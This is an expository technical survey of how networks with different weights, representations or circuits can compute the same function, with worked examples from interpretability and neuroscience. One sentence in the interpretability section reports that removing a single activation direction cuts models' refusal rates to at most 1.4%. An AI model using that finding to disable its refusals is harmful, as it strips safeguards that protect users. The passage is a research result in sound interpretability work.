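Robustness to input noise doesn't select them either. Random noise in the inputs raises the expected error in proportion to ‖W₂W₁‖², which depends only on the product of the weight matrices. Robustness therefore favours least-squares solutions but leaves HᵀH almost unconstrained.

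When the noise is in the weights instead, large output weights amplify errors in W₁, which reach the output through W₂, and large hidden activities amplify errors in W₂, which multiply those activities. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error rises in proportion to ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖², and only the solutions with minimum representation norm minimize it.

If every weight in the first example receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the expected squared error is about 0.0004 for the pair of identity matrices, 0.0022 for the third network and 0.02 for the second. Input noise would affect all three equally.

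Braun and colleagues tested these ideas in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons, trained on MNIST digits from small starting weights. They first changed one trained network so that its activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before, although its exact outputs could change.

They then changed networks trained from eight random starts in four ways. Rescaling neurons, adding neurons with output weights of zero, and duplicating neurons while halving their output weights all preserved the function exactly. The fourth change altered input weights only in directions absent from the training images, so it preserved the outputs on those images but not on every possible input.

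Without noise, none of the four changes raised the test error. Input noise harmed only the networks with altered weights in the unused directions, because noise activates those directions. Weight noise harmed the networks with rescaled, added or duplicated neurons more than it harmed the original networks. Duplication did the least damage of the three, since the noise in the copies partly averages out. The results match the linear theory, but because they compare trained networks with deliberately altered ones, they don't show that the trained networks had the most robust weights possible.

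### Essential and auxiliary similarities in nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, HᵀH is the sum of vvᵀ over all hidden neurons, where v lists a neuron's activities across the inputs. Theiss and colleagues prove that every symmetry in their catalogue affects hidden activity only through three operations and their inverses. Adding a neuron adds its term to the sum, duplicating a neuron repeats its term, and scaling a neuron's activity by c multiplies its term by c².

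For ReLU, this divides HᵀH into two parts. The essential part comes from neurons on hyperplanes where the sum of ‖w‖a from the equivalence criterion is not zero. Every equivalent network must have at least one neuron on each of these hyperplanes. The auxiliary part comes from all the other neurons, including those that cancel each other out or have output weights of zero. The function doesn't fix even the essential part, because scaling can give each of its terms any positive weight and a neuron's mirror image can sometimes replace it.

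Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, a task with four inputs, (±1, ±1). The output should be positive when the two signs differ and negative when they match. They trained 1,000 networks with two ReLU neurons, of which 296 reached almost zero error. These fell into six types in two families, one that uses x₂ − x₁ and one that uses x₁ + x₂. Here is one network from each family, rescaled to give round numbers:

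A: 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2) + 1

B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1

| Input | Output of both | Hidden activity in A | Hidden activity in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | (2, 4) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | −1 | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |

The networks agree on all four inputs but not elsewhere. At (0, 2), for example, A gives 1 and B gives −1. The similarities between different inputs (the off-diagonal entries of HᵀH) correlate at −0.03 across the two networks.

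Adding the neuron ReLU(3x₁ + 3x₂ + 6) to A with an output weight of zero leaves A's function the same for every input, but raises the correlation with B from −0.03 to 0.99. The new neuron is a scaled copy of B's first neuron, and its large auxiliary term outweighs the essential part. Someone who saw only the similarities would conclude that A works like B.

Theiss and colleagues prove that this freedom grows with width. Adding neurons widens the range of possible correlations with any fixed reference until it reaches limits that don't depend on the network's function. These limits are normally −1 and 1 when the number of test inputs is at most the input dimension plus one. For P such inputs, P(P − 1)/2 − 1 spare neurons are enough to reach them. With 100 images of 784 pixels each, 4,949 spare neurons would let a ReLU network match almost any pattern of similarities, or its opposite, without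 changing its function.

This also weakens the argument that harder tasks force networks towards the same representation by leaving fewer solutions. If networks grow along with their tasks, as they often do in practice, the extra neurons can add as much freedom as the harder tasks remove.

### When minimum norm gives a unique answer

In ReLU networks that meet a condition on their linear terms, minimising the sum of all squared weights and biases removes the auxiliary part, because a spare neuron adds to the sum without helping to compute the function. Each essential hyperplane's contribution to HᵀH is then scaled by the size of its total ‖w‖a. The same total determines how much the hyperplane contributes to the function, so the similarities in HᵀH reflect how much each hyperplane matters.

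Theiss and colleagues prove that HᵀH is unique, and stays the same at greater widths, if two conditions hold. The first is that neurons on the essential hyperplanes, each pointing in a suitable direction, can produce the function's linear remainder without other neurons. The second is that the essential hyperplanes are linearly independent. For a network with one output, this means that no hyperplane's input weights and bias are a weighted sum of the others'. All six types of XOR network meet both conditions.

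Independence is a severe restriction in wide networks. In a network with 10 inputs and one output, each hidden neuron has 10 input weights and one bias, so at most 11 hyperplanes can be independent. A network with 100 essential hyperplanes therefore can't satisfy the condition. Its minimum might still be unique, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The tent function from earlier shows that two networks can compute the same function with the same minimum sum of squared weights and still have different hidden representations. Reversing all three neurons changes neither the function nor the sum, which is about 9.7. In the original network, the squared hidden activity is about 15 for x = 2 and 0 for x = −2, and reversing the neurons swaps these values.

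Minimum representation norm can also fail because the total it minimises may have no minimum. For example, the single neuron ReLU(x − 2) is always off when tested only on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. Scaling up its input weight and bias leaves its activity at zero, while its output weight can shrink towards zero, so the total keeps falling.

### Nearly equal output probabilities

Classifiers and language models turn scores, called logits, into probabilities for each possible label or next token. In many of these models, the logit for label y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the last hidden representation of input x and g(y) is a vector for the label. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their vectors span all available dimensions, one model's f is an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

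This is weaker than fixing HᵀH, since multiplying by diag(10, 0.1) is an invertible linear transformation that can change HᵀH. Researchers therefore compare these models using measures that ignore such transformations, such as the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear transformation relates the two representations exactly.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the guarantee disappears when the probabilities are only nearly equal. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Minimising it is the standard way to train a student on a teacher's probabilities.

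KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely labels. Suppose a teacher gives a picture probabilities of 0.9999 for cat, 0.00009 for dog and 0.00001 for car, and a student swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.00018. But the teacher's logit for dog is 2.2 higher than for car, while the student's is 2.2 lower, so the two models may place the picture in very different positions relative to dogs and cars.

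The proof uses the same idea. Nielsen and colleagues build two models whose labels are arranged in different orders around a circle, then lengthen the label vectors, which makes both models more confident. As the length grows from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models falls from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between their representations never exceeds 0.001.

They also found rearranged labels in networks trained on CIFAR-10 images with two-dimensional representations. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof because the networks' probabilities weren't close (the KL divergence was about 1.1). In separate tests on artificial data, wider networks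 learned more similar representations.

A stricter measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the average squared difference between the two models' logits, D², after subtracting each model's mean logit for every input. They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(m·μ)

where m is the number of dimensions in the representation and μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of its m main directions. If μ is tiny, even a small D² permits very different representations.

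KL divergence can also limit D², but only if no label's probability ever falls below some value τ. The bound is D² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 100 labels, τ can't exceed 0.01, so the multiplier is at least about 8,500. If some probabilities are as low as one in a million, the multiplier is about 760 million.

Nielsen and colleagues then trained students either to minimise KL divergence or to match the teacher's logits directly. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students each.

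| Data | Student's training target | Accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 7 labels | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Artificial, 7 labels | Squared logit difference | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 images | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 images | Squared logit difference | 49.3% | 0.76 |

On a third dataset, of bird pictures, a linear classifier could predict attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representation, but it did barely better than chance on the representations of students trained with KL divergence.

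Part of the gap may come from incomplete training. On the artificial and bird data, the students trained on logits ended with a lower KL divergence than those trained to minimise it. The experiments therefore don't compare students equally close to the teacher, but they do show that a student can match the teacher's accuracy without reproducing the teacher's representation.

### Does ordinary training choose a minimum-norm solution?

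This freedom would matter little if ordinary training always ended at a minimum-norm solution with a unique HᵀH. In linear networks there is some reason to expect this. Under gradient flow, the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ stays constant, just as a² − b² does in the network a·b·x. The difference is zero for solutions with minimum weight norm, so a network that starts from tiny weights and reaches zero error ends close to one of them. For the second network in the first example, the difference is diag(−99.99, 99.99), so gradient flow can reach that network only from starting weights with the same difference. Weight decay shrinks the difference directly.

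The argument is weaker for nonlinear networks. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (2020) proves that, even for a single ReLU neuron, no explicit function of the weights describes which solution gradient flow reaches. The sum of squared weights is an explicit function of the weights, so it can't be a general rule for predicting the solution in ReLU networks.

Random noise during training can also select a different representation. When the training outputs are noisy, stochastic gradient descent behaves approximately as if it penalised large gradients. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show that in deep linear networks this penalty makes HᵀH the same, apart from scale, in every hidden layer. The same is true across two networks with different depths and widths, even if one receives linearly transformed versions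 of the other's inputs. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports this match in an experiment with two deep linear networks trained on differently transformed MNIST digits.

The shared representation is generally not the one with minimum weight norm. If the task is to return (2, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged, and the noise in the second output has 16 times the variance of the noise in the first, solving Ziyin and Chuang's equations gives a third answer.

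| What selects the solution | HᵀH, apart from scale |
|---|---|
| Minimum weight norm | diag(4, 1) |
| Minimum representation norm | diag(2, 1) |
| Noise in gradient descent | diag(1, 2) |

With equal noise in both outputs, the last row would be diag(2, 1). So the similarities can depend on which outputs were noisy, even though the function doesn't.

Ziyin and Chuang also show that weight decay breaks the perfect agreement between networks, and so does gradient flow, which preserves the imbalance of the starting weights. Their proof covers only linear layers and requires noise that is independent of the inputs. They note that real models typically score about 0.2 on a similarity measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

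Anyone relying on minimum norm should therefore check that the trained network is near the minimum. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the smallest sum of squared weights is twice the sum of the singular values of W₂W₁. In the first example this minimum is 4, and the second network's sum is 50 times as large. For a ReLU network that meets the condition on its linear terms, the minimum is twice the sum of the sizes of the ‖w‖a totals. Each total must include all the neurons that share a hyperplane, or a cancelling pair will seem to contribute to the function.

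A network whose sum of squared weights is close to the minimum may still have a noticeably different hidden representation from the one at the minimum. If a linear neuron's input and output weights both equal 1, raising the square of the input weight to 1.15 and lowering the square of the output weight to 0.87 preserves the function. The sum of squares rises by only 1%, but the neuron's term in HᵀH grows by 15%.

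The minimum must also determine a unique HᵀH, which it does not do for the tent function. The results of Theiss and colleagues don't provide a test for deeper nonlinear networks, but researchers can still vary the starting weights and the weight decay and see whether HᵀH changes. As with weights, though, runs may agree because they share a training method, and another system with the same function may have learned differently.

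## Testing claims about circuits inside trained models

Networks with different weights and different hidden activity can compute the same function, so a researcher cannot tell from a network's outputs how it computes them. But a researcher who has the trained model can change its internal activity and see how the output responds. These interventions test claims about how that model works, but not claims about the process that generated its training data, because the researcher intervenes only on the model.

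Take the earlier task of adding two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The training data may come from ordinary addition, with 113 subtracted where necessary, but a network can instead give each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The correct answer scores 1 and every other answer scores less, whichever whole-number frequency k from 1 to 56 the network uses. So at least 56 methods get every sum right, and none of them produced the data. Interventions can show which frequencies a trained network relies on. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that networks trained on group multiplication, a family of tasks that includes modular addition, use components that vary with the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training.

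### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often describe a model's mechanism as a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces some behaviour without the rest of the model. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues asked whether such an explanation is unique. They trained networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that several circuits, several interpretations and several ways of matching an algorithm to the neurons met the field's criteria at once.

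A hand-built example shows how this can happen. Let ⊕ stand for XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose a network's output is v₁ ⊕ v₂ ⊕ v₃ ⊕ v₄, with

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₂

The whole network computes x₂, and so do three of the 15 smaller subsets of its components: v₁ alone, v₄ alone, and v₂ with v₃. No two of these three subsets share a component. A search that deletes one component at a time would stop immediately and keep all four, because deleting any one of them changes the function.

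*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a similar network to distinguish several meanings of "minimal circuit". The full set of four components is minimal only in the sense that no single component can be removed. The pair v₂ and v₃ meets a stricter standard, since no part of it works alone, but it is larger than the smallest circuit. Two researchers could each report a minimal circuit for this network and have no components in common.

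A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examined which conditions produce equivalent circuits in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness, so a network's sparsity does not reliably indicate that its circuit is unique. Task complexity was a strong predictor, and on simpler tasks the networks collapsed to one causal pathway but had more redundant circuits.

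Language models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a task in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found one circuit, then searched for another with a penalty on reusing the first one's connections. Each circuit got every example right when all connections outside it carried zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96 of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

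Each circuit can do the task, but this doesn't show that the full model uses both. The search chooses among about 32,500 connections, so it could assemble a working subnetwork that plays little part in the model's normal operation. When Chen and colleagues deleted each circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. However, the search had also favoured circuits whose removal does damage. Deleting the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second one's connections in place, yet the model fails, so the second circuit works in isolation but doesn't serve as a backup for the first. Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful, but that nobody should call one of them *the* mechanism for a task.

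Two different circuits may also perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this in five Pythia language models with a task that requires only copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They searched for circuits using tokens of different frequencies, from rare to common, and found 75 circuits by running three searches per condition. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, which might suggest that the models handled those tokens differently, but connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches found different circuits even when they used the same group of tokens.

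To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. Deleting components showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference. The Pythia result covers only connections between whole components, so the Pythia models could still process rare tokens differently at a finer level, such as in individual features within a component.

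The way researchers score a circuit can hide these differences. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only those the search selected. In the Pythia experiments, this raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

The forum post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* replies that an explanation "need not be unique" and succeeds if it is sufficient to explain and control the behaviour within a stated range of inputs. This standard is reasonable for someone who wants to edit a model, as long as they also look for other routes to the same behaviour. The post recommends a systematic search for such bypasses, since disabling one circuit may achieve little if another can take over. The standard doesn't help someone who wants to infer the structure of the data source from the circuit, because an equally good circuit could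 suggest a different structure.

### How many interventions a claim needs

Researchers can test some claims about a mechanism without identifying every detail of it. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) work out when a finite experiment can establish such a claim. They define a certificate as a rule that may stop the experiment at any time and assert the claim, with a probability of at most α of doing so if the claim is false.

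Whether a certificate can succeed depends on the information distance D*. It measures how much evidence an average intervention gives against the nearest mechanism for which the claim is false, when the experimenter divides the interventions in the best possible way. If D* is positive, any certificate that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. If D* is zero, the chance of asserting the claim never rises above α, however long the experiment runs.

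He and colleagues give an example in which D* is zero for every test of inputs and outputs. One network has four noisy units with feedback connections between them, and the other is a chain in which signals only move forward. At a chosen delay, both give exactly the same output probabilities for each input, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them. They differ in integrated information, a measure of how much a system's parts constrain one another, which is 0.28 bits for the first and zero for the second. But recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

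For circuits, a typical claim is that some set of at most three hidden units carries the answer with a success rate above 90%. Suppose the best such set actually succeeds 94% of the time. The nearest mechanism that makes the claim false has a success rate of exactly 90%, so

D* = 0.94·log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06·log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is about 3.00, so the lower bound is 3.00/0.0102, or about 293 interventions. The certificate from He and colleagues needed a median of 1,280 interventions in a network with this success rate, partly because it also had to find the best set among 42 candidates. The number of interventions needed rises quickly as the success rate approaches the threshold.

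| Success rate of the best set | Lower bound | Median number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |

Halving the gap to the threshold requires roughly four times as many interventions. The number needed depends on the gap rather than the size of the circuit, so a claim about two units can be much harder to establish than a claim about four.

The usual practice is to measure each candidate circuit on a batch of prompts and report the best score. This favours candidates that scored well on those prompts by chance. In He and colleagues' language-model tests, 38% of the best scores on 100 prompts supported a claim that was false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, 16% still did. The certificate made no such error in 3,600 trials.

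How much testing a claim needs also depends on its wording. An experimenter can show that at most three components are enough by finding one such set that works. Showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set, so the number of interventions is the sum of those needed for each one.

### Circuit size in equally accurate networks

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Each network had six hidden units and reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carried the running answer, they ran a network on two different beginnings of a sequence, copied the activity of some units from one run into the other, and let the network continue.

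For example, suppose the original beginning is 101, which has an even number of ones, and the other is 100, which has an odd number. The sequence continues with 110. If the copied units carry the running answer, copying them should change the final answer from even to odd. The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of two beginnings and a continuation. In half of these combinations, both beginnings give the same answer, so copying no units scores about 50%. A score above 90% requires the copying to work in more than 80% of the remaining combinations.

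At that threshold, the smallest successful set had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen networks and four units in one network. Networks with perfect accuracy on the same task therefore differed in how many units carried the answer.

The researchers repeated the test on GPT-2 small and on five models with the same architecture that differed from one another only in their seed. The components were attention heads, the parallel units within a transformer's attention layers. The task was again to identify Mary or John, and the researchers replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from a prompt with the opposite answer. The table gives the results for the 14 heads with the largest individual effects in each model.

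| Model | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% | Layers of the smallest set at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 7, 8, 8 |
| Seed 21 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 49 | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 81 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 343 | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 8, 10 |
| Seed 777 | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 8, 9 |

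Models that differ only in their seed can have circuits of different sizes, depending on the threshold. All five models need two heads at the 90% threshold, but two of them need a third at 95%. The head numbers also differ between models, but this matters little because heads in the same layer can swap places without changing the function. Layers are easier to compare, and four of the five models use one head from layer 8 and one from layer 10.

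The success rates also explain why some of these claims take many interventions to establish. Certifying that two heads are enough took a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343, whose best pair barely passes the threshold.

In larger models, nobody can tabulate every possible circuit in advance. He and colleagues therefore tested seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks each. Before the main test, they searched for promising sets of heads, estimated their success rates in a pilot experiment, and recorded each claim and how many interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

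The result shows that the researchers could predict the resources needed to test a claim and then carry out the test in a model of realistic size. The high success rate doesn't mean that 99% of proposed circuits are correct, because the researchers chose claims that the pilot had already made likely, and many concerned the same model and task at slightly different thresholds.

They also certified 118 claims that no smaller set of heads was enough. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together determined the exact circuit size. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed exactly three.

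These certificates establish which heads can carry the answer at the last token. They don't show how earlier parts of the model computed which name or capital was correct, and two models could do that differently even if their final circuits looked the same.

The same approach works for other components. In five models that refused most harmful requests, He and colleagues certified with 120 to 200 queries that removing a single direction of hidden activity would stop most refusals. Removing it lowered the models' refusal rates from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

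### The same picture from differently organised networks

Even a complete account of a trained model might not describe the system that produced its data. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a visual example in which both the model and that system can be inspected.

Kumar and colleagues took their teacher network from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. Between choices, an evolutionary algorithm varied the networks' weights and connections. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the teacher, which draws a skull, into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained a student with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colour of every pixel.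 The student's picture looks identical to the teacher's.

Because the input is only a position, we can also draw each hidden neuron's activity as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the student, the hidden neurons' pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

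Kumar and colleagues then varied individual weights. In the evolved network, this often produced another orderly skull, such as one with a wider or narrower mouth opening. In the student, it distorted the picture and usually broke the symmetry.

Two networks can compute the same function but respond differently when we change a weight. Suppose one network computes |x| with a single unit and another computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x| for every x. If we multiply the output of the first network's unit by 1.5, both sides of the graph become steeper. If we multiply only ReLU(x) by 1.5 in the second, the output at x = 1 rises to 1.5 while the output at x = −1 stays at 1. The first network stays symmetric when we rescale its unit, but the second is symmetric only if its two units have equal weights.

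One objection is that the student may contain the same orderly features as the evolved network, but with its hidden activity rotated so that the features are mixed across neurons and no single neuron looks meaningful. Kumar and colleagues tested this by examining the main directions of variation in the activity and by changing the weights in random directions. The student still looked disorganised, while the evolved network still produced meaningful variations. Students with only ReLU neurons also looked disorganised.

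The comparison is mostly visual and covers three pictures, so it doesn't show how often training fails to reproduce a teacher's organisation. The evolved networks also came from an unusual process in which people chose among the pictures at every step. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that similar disorganisation may harm large models' ability to generalise and learn new things. In their example, GPT-3, an old language model, added up pencils and pens correctly but failed with chickens and ducks. That example concerns different outputs rather than different mechanisms behind the same output.

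### When training does reproduce part of the process

There is also reason to expect trained networks to resemble the process that generated their data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that networks reach a low error by compressing the data, and that representing this process helps them do so. Experiments with a known process suggest that networks represent it selectively.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) describes networks trained on data generated by a designed law. Each example was a board with five slots. Each slot had a sum, but the correct prediction depended only on the sum in slot 1. The experiment used linear probes, which are linear models trained to read a quantity from a network's hidden activity. The table gives the share of new boards on which a probe recovered the sum.

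| Sum | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, needed for the prediction | 26–37% | 97–98% |
| Slots 2 to 5, not needed | 24–37% | 5–10% |

When the task changed so that any slot could determine the answer, probes recovered all five sums on 88% to 95% of boards. The networks thus learned to represent the parts of the process that affected their training target, while the other parts became harder to read. Those other parts may not have disappeared, since a more flexible probe with a hidden layer still recovered the unneeded sums on about 38% of boards, down from 60%. A successful probe shows only that the activity contains the sum, so showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

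*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) considers a network whose initial weights implement an explicit algorithm for processing images of textures. After ordinary training, the weights generally can no longer be interpreted as that algorithm, because training improves the output without requiring the weights to stay related to the algorithm. The architecture may still resemble the algorithm even when the trained weights no longer implement it.

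Researchers who need a trained network with a known circuit therefore constrain its internal steps as well as its outputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method that first compiles a short program into transformer weights. A second transformer then learns to match the first under interventions on internal activity, so that it keeps the circuit while its weights become more like those of an ordinary trained model. Only 8 of the 30 candidates built this way passed the check that the second model reproduced the first.

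Models with hand-written circuits can also be used to check the tests themselves. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, from 2024, applied formal criteria to six published circuits. The hand-written circuits met the criteria, while those found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. The mixed results for trained models are therefore unlikely to mean that no circuit can meet the criteria.

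A similar limit applies more generally to inferring algorithms from examples. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) cites Gold's 1967 theorem that no method can identify every computable function from input-output examples, even with an endless supply of them. The paper proposes also training on a record of the intermediate steps. This gives the student evidence about the procedure, but it requires access to the teacher's internal steps, which the researcher may not have.

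### A procedure for testing a mechanism claim

These results suggest the following order of work for someone who has a trained model and a proposed circuit.

1. State the claim and a rival before testing. The rival should be a specific mechanism that gives the same outputs but makes the claim false. For the modular-addition network, the claim might be that it relies on frequency 5, and the rival that it relies on frequency 12. Fix the inputs and the success threshold at the same time.

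2. Choose an intervention for which the two mechanisms predict different results. Removing the frequency-5 wave from the hidden activity should ruin the answers under the claim and leave them unchanged under the rival. If no available intervention separates them, D* is zero and more data will not help. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post about choosing between candidate circuits, found that counterfactual interventions separated candidates better than simpler tests but still left some connections ambiguous.

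3. Estimate the cost in a pilot, then test on new prompts. If the best circuit is only one percentage point above the threshold, plan for tens of thousands of interventions or choose a lower threshold before the main test.

4. Repeat the search with different prompts and reasonable changes to the analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuit evidence often does not survive such changes. Test each circuit on the inputs used to find the others, and keep only the selected connections when scoring it.

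5. Run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that common methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. If the untrained network gives an equally convincing circuit, the method has not found something that training produced.

6. Train several seeds and compare them after removing differences that don't matter, such as the order of heads within a layer. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper on when two trained models count as the same, argues that any such comparison must state which differences it ignores. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test whether two models share an interpretation without first having to describe it.

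The conclusion should then match the test that supports it.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One set of three heads passes the threshold | Three heads are enough in this model, on inputs of this kind |
| No smaller set passes either | The circuit size is exactly three at this threshold |
| The same pattern recurs across seeds | This architecture and training method tend to produce the pattern |
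| Interventions on the data source give the results that the model predicts | The source shares the tested part of the mechanism |

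## Drawing conclusions about brains and other natural systems from fitted networks

When neuroscientists fit a network to recordings from a brain, the brain is the teacher and the network is the student. Nobody knows the brain's true parameters, so nobody can measure how far the student's weights are from them. Symmetries, limited data and starting weights can make them differ, just as they do with an artificial teacher. A natural system also adds further difficulties.

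Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, list several obstacles to recovering a circuit's true weights from recordings. An experiment usually covers only a few conditions, and it records some of the circuit's neurons but never all of its inputs. The measurements are noisy and can be distorted. Calcium imaging, for example, tracks neurons through a fluorescent signal that blurs fast changes. Model neurons also leave out much of the biology, so a weight in the model may have no exact counterpart in the brain. Even a unique best-fitting value therefore need not be the strength of a real synapse.

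### Similar rhythms from different circuits

Biologists call it degeneracy when circuits with different structures do the same job. In a well-known demonstration, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modeled the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-part pattern that a small group of neurons produces in the lobster's stomach nervous system. Their model circuit had three cells: a pacemaker and two followers called LP and PY. They simulated 20,250,000 versions of it by combining five or six versions of each cell with five or six strengths for each of the seven synapses. The strengths ranged from zero to 100 nanosiemens, and the highest nearly fixes the receiving cell's voltage. They compared the simulated rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters.

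| Requirement | Circuits that meet it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The three cells fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| 15 features of the rhythm also lie within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 features lie within 10% of those of one chosen circuit | 633 | 0.003% |

The 452,516 circuits in the second row included every combination of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested. Most synapses covered the full range even among the 633 circuits in the last row. The seventh synapse, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the 452,516 circuits. It is also weak in real lobsters, so the rhythm provided good evidence about one of the seven strengths.

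These numbers describe a model and don't show how much real lobsters differ. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues question whether a database of simulations can settle that, and they consider the matter open. But Prinz and colleagues cite some direct evidence from measurements of the same identified neuron in different animals, where the densities of its ion channels varied severalfold. If synapses vary as much, the species has no single set of true weights, and parameters fitted to one animal may be wrong for another.

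### A good fit that leaves the rates undetermined

In *Simulating is not always understanding*, Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) work through an example from cell division in frog embryos. The cell steadily makes a protein called cyclin B, which activates an enzyme. When the enzyme's activity passes a threshold, a molecular switch turns on, the cell divides and the cyclin breaks down. The cycle then starts again.

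Gelens and colleagues compared two models of the cell cycle, both of which can reproduce a period of about 40 minutes. The detailed model has 13 free parameters: the rates at which the cell makes and breaks down cyclin, and 11 rates inside the switch. The minimal model has only three, because it replaces the inside of the switch with a measured curve relating the enzyme's activity to that of the machinery that breaks down cyclin. They scanned pairs of synthesis and breakdown rates to find which allowed a period between 39 and 41 minutes. About 85% of the pairs did in the detailed model, because the 11 internal rates could compensate, compared with only about 2% in the minimal model.

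A correct period is therefore almost no evidence about the two rates in the detailed model. The switch's response curve does narrow them down. Experimenters measure it by holding cyclin at fixed levels and observing whether the switch is on or off.

One could object that the comparison is unfair, because only the minimal model uses the curve. Gelens and colleagues reply that fitting the detailed model to the curve would still not determine its 11 internal rates, because many combinations of them give the same curve. They argue this without running another simulation. The curve might well narrow the synthesis and breakdown rates in the detailed model too, but determining the internal rates would probably require measuring the molecules inside the switch.

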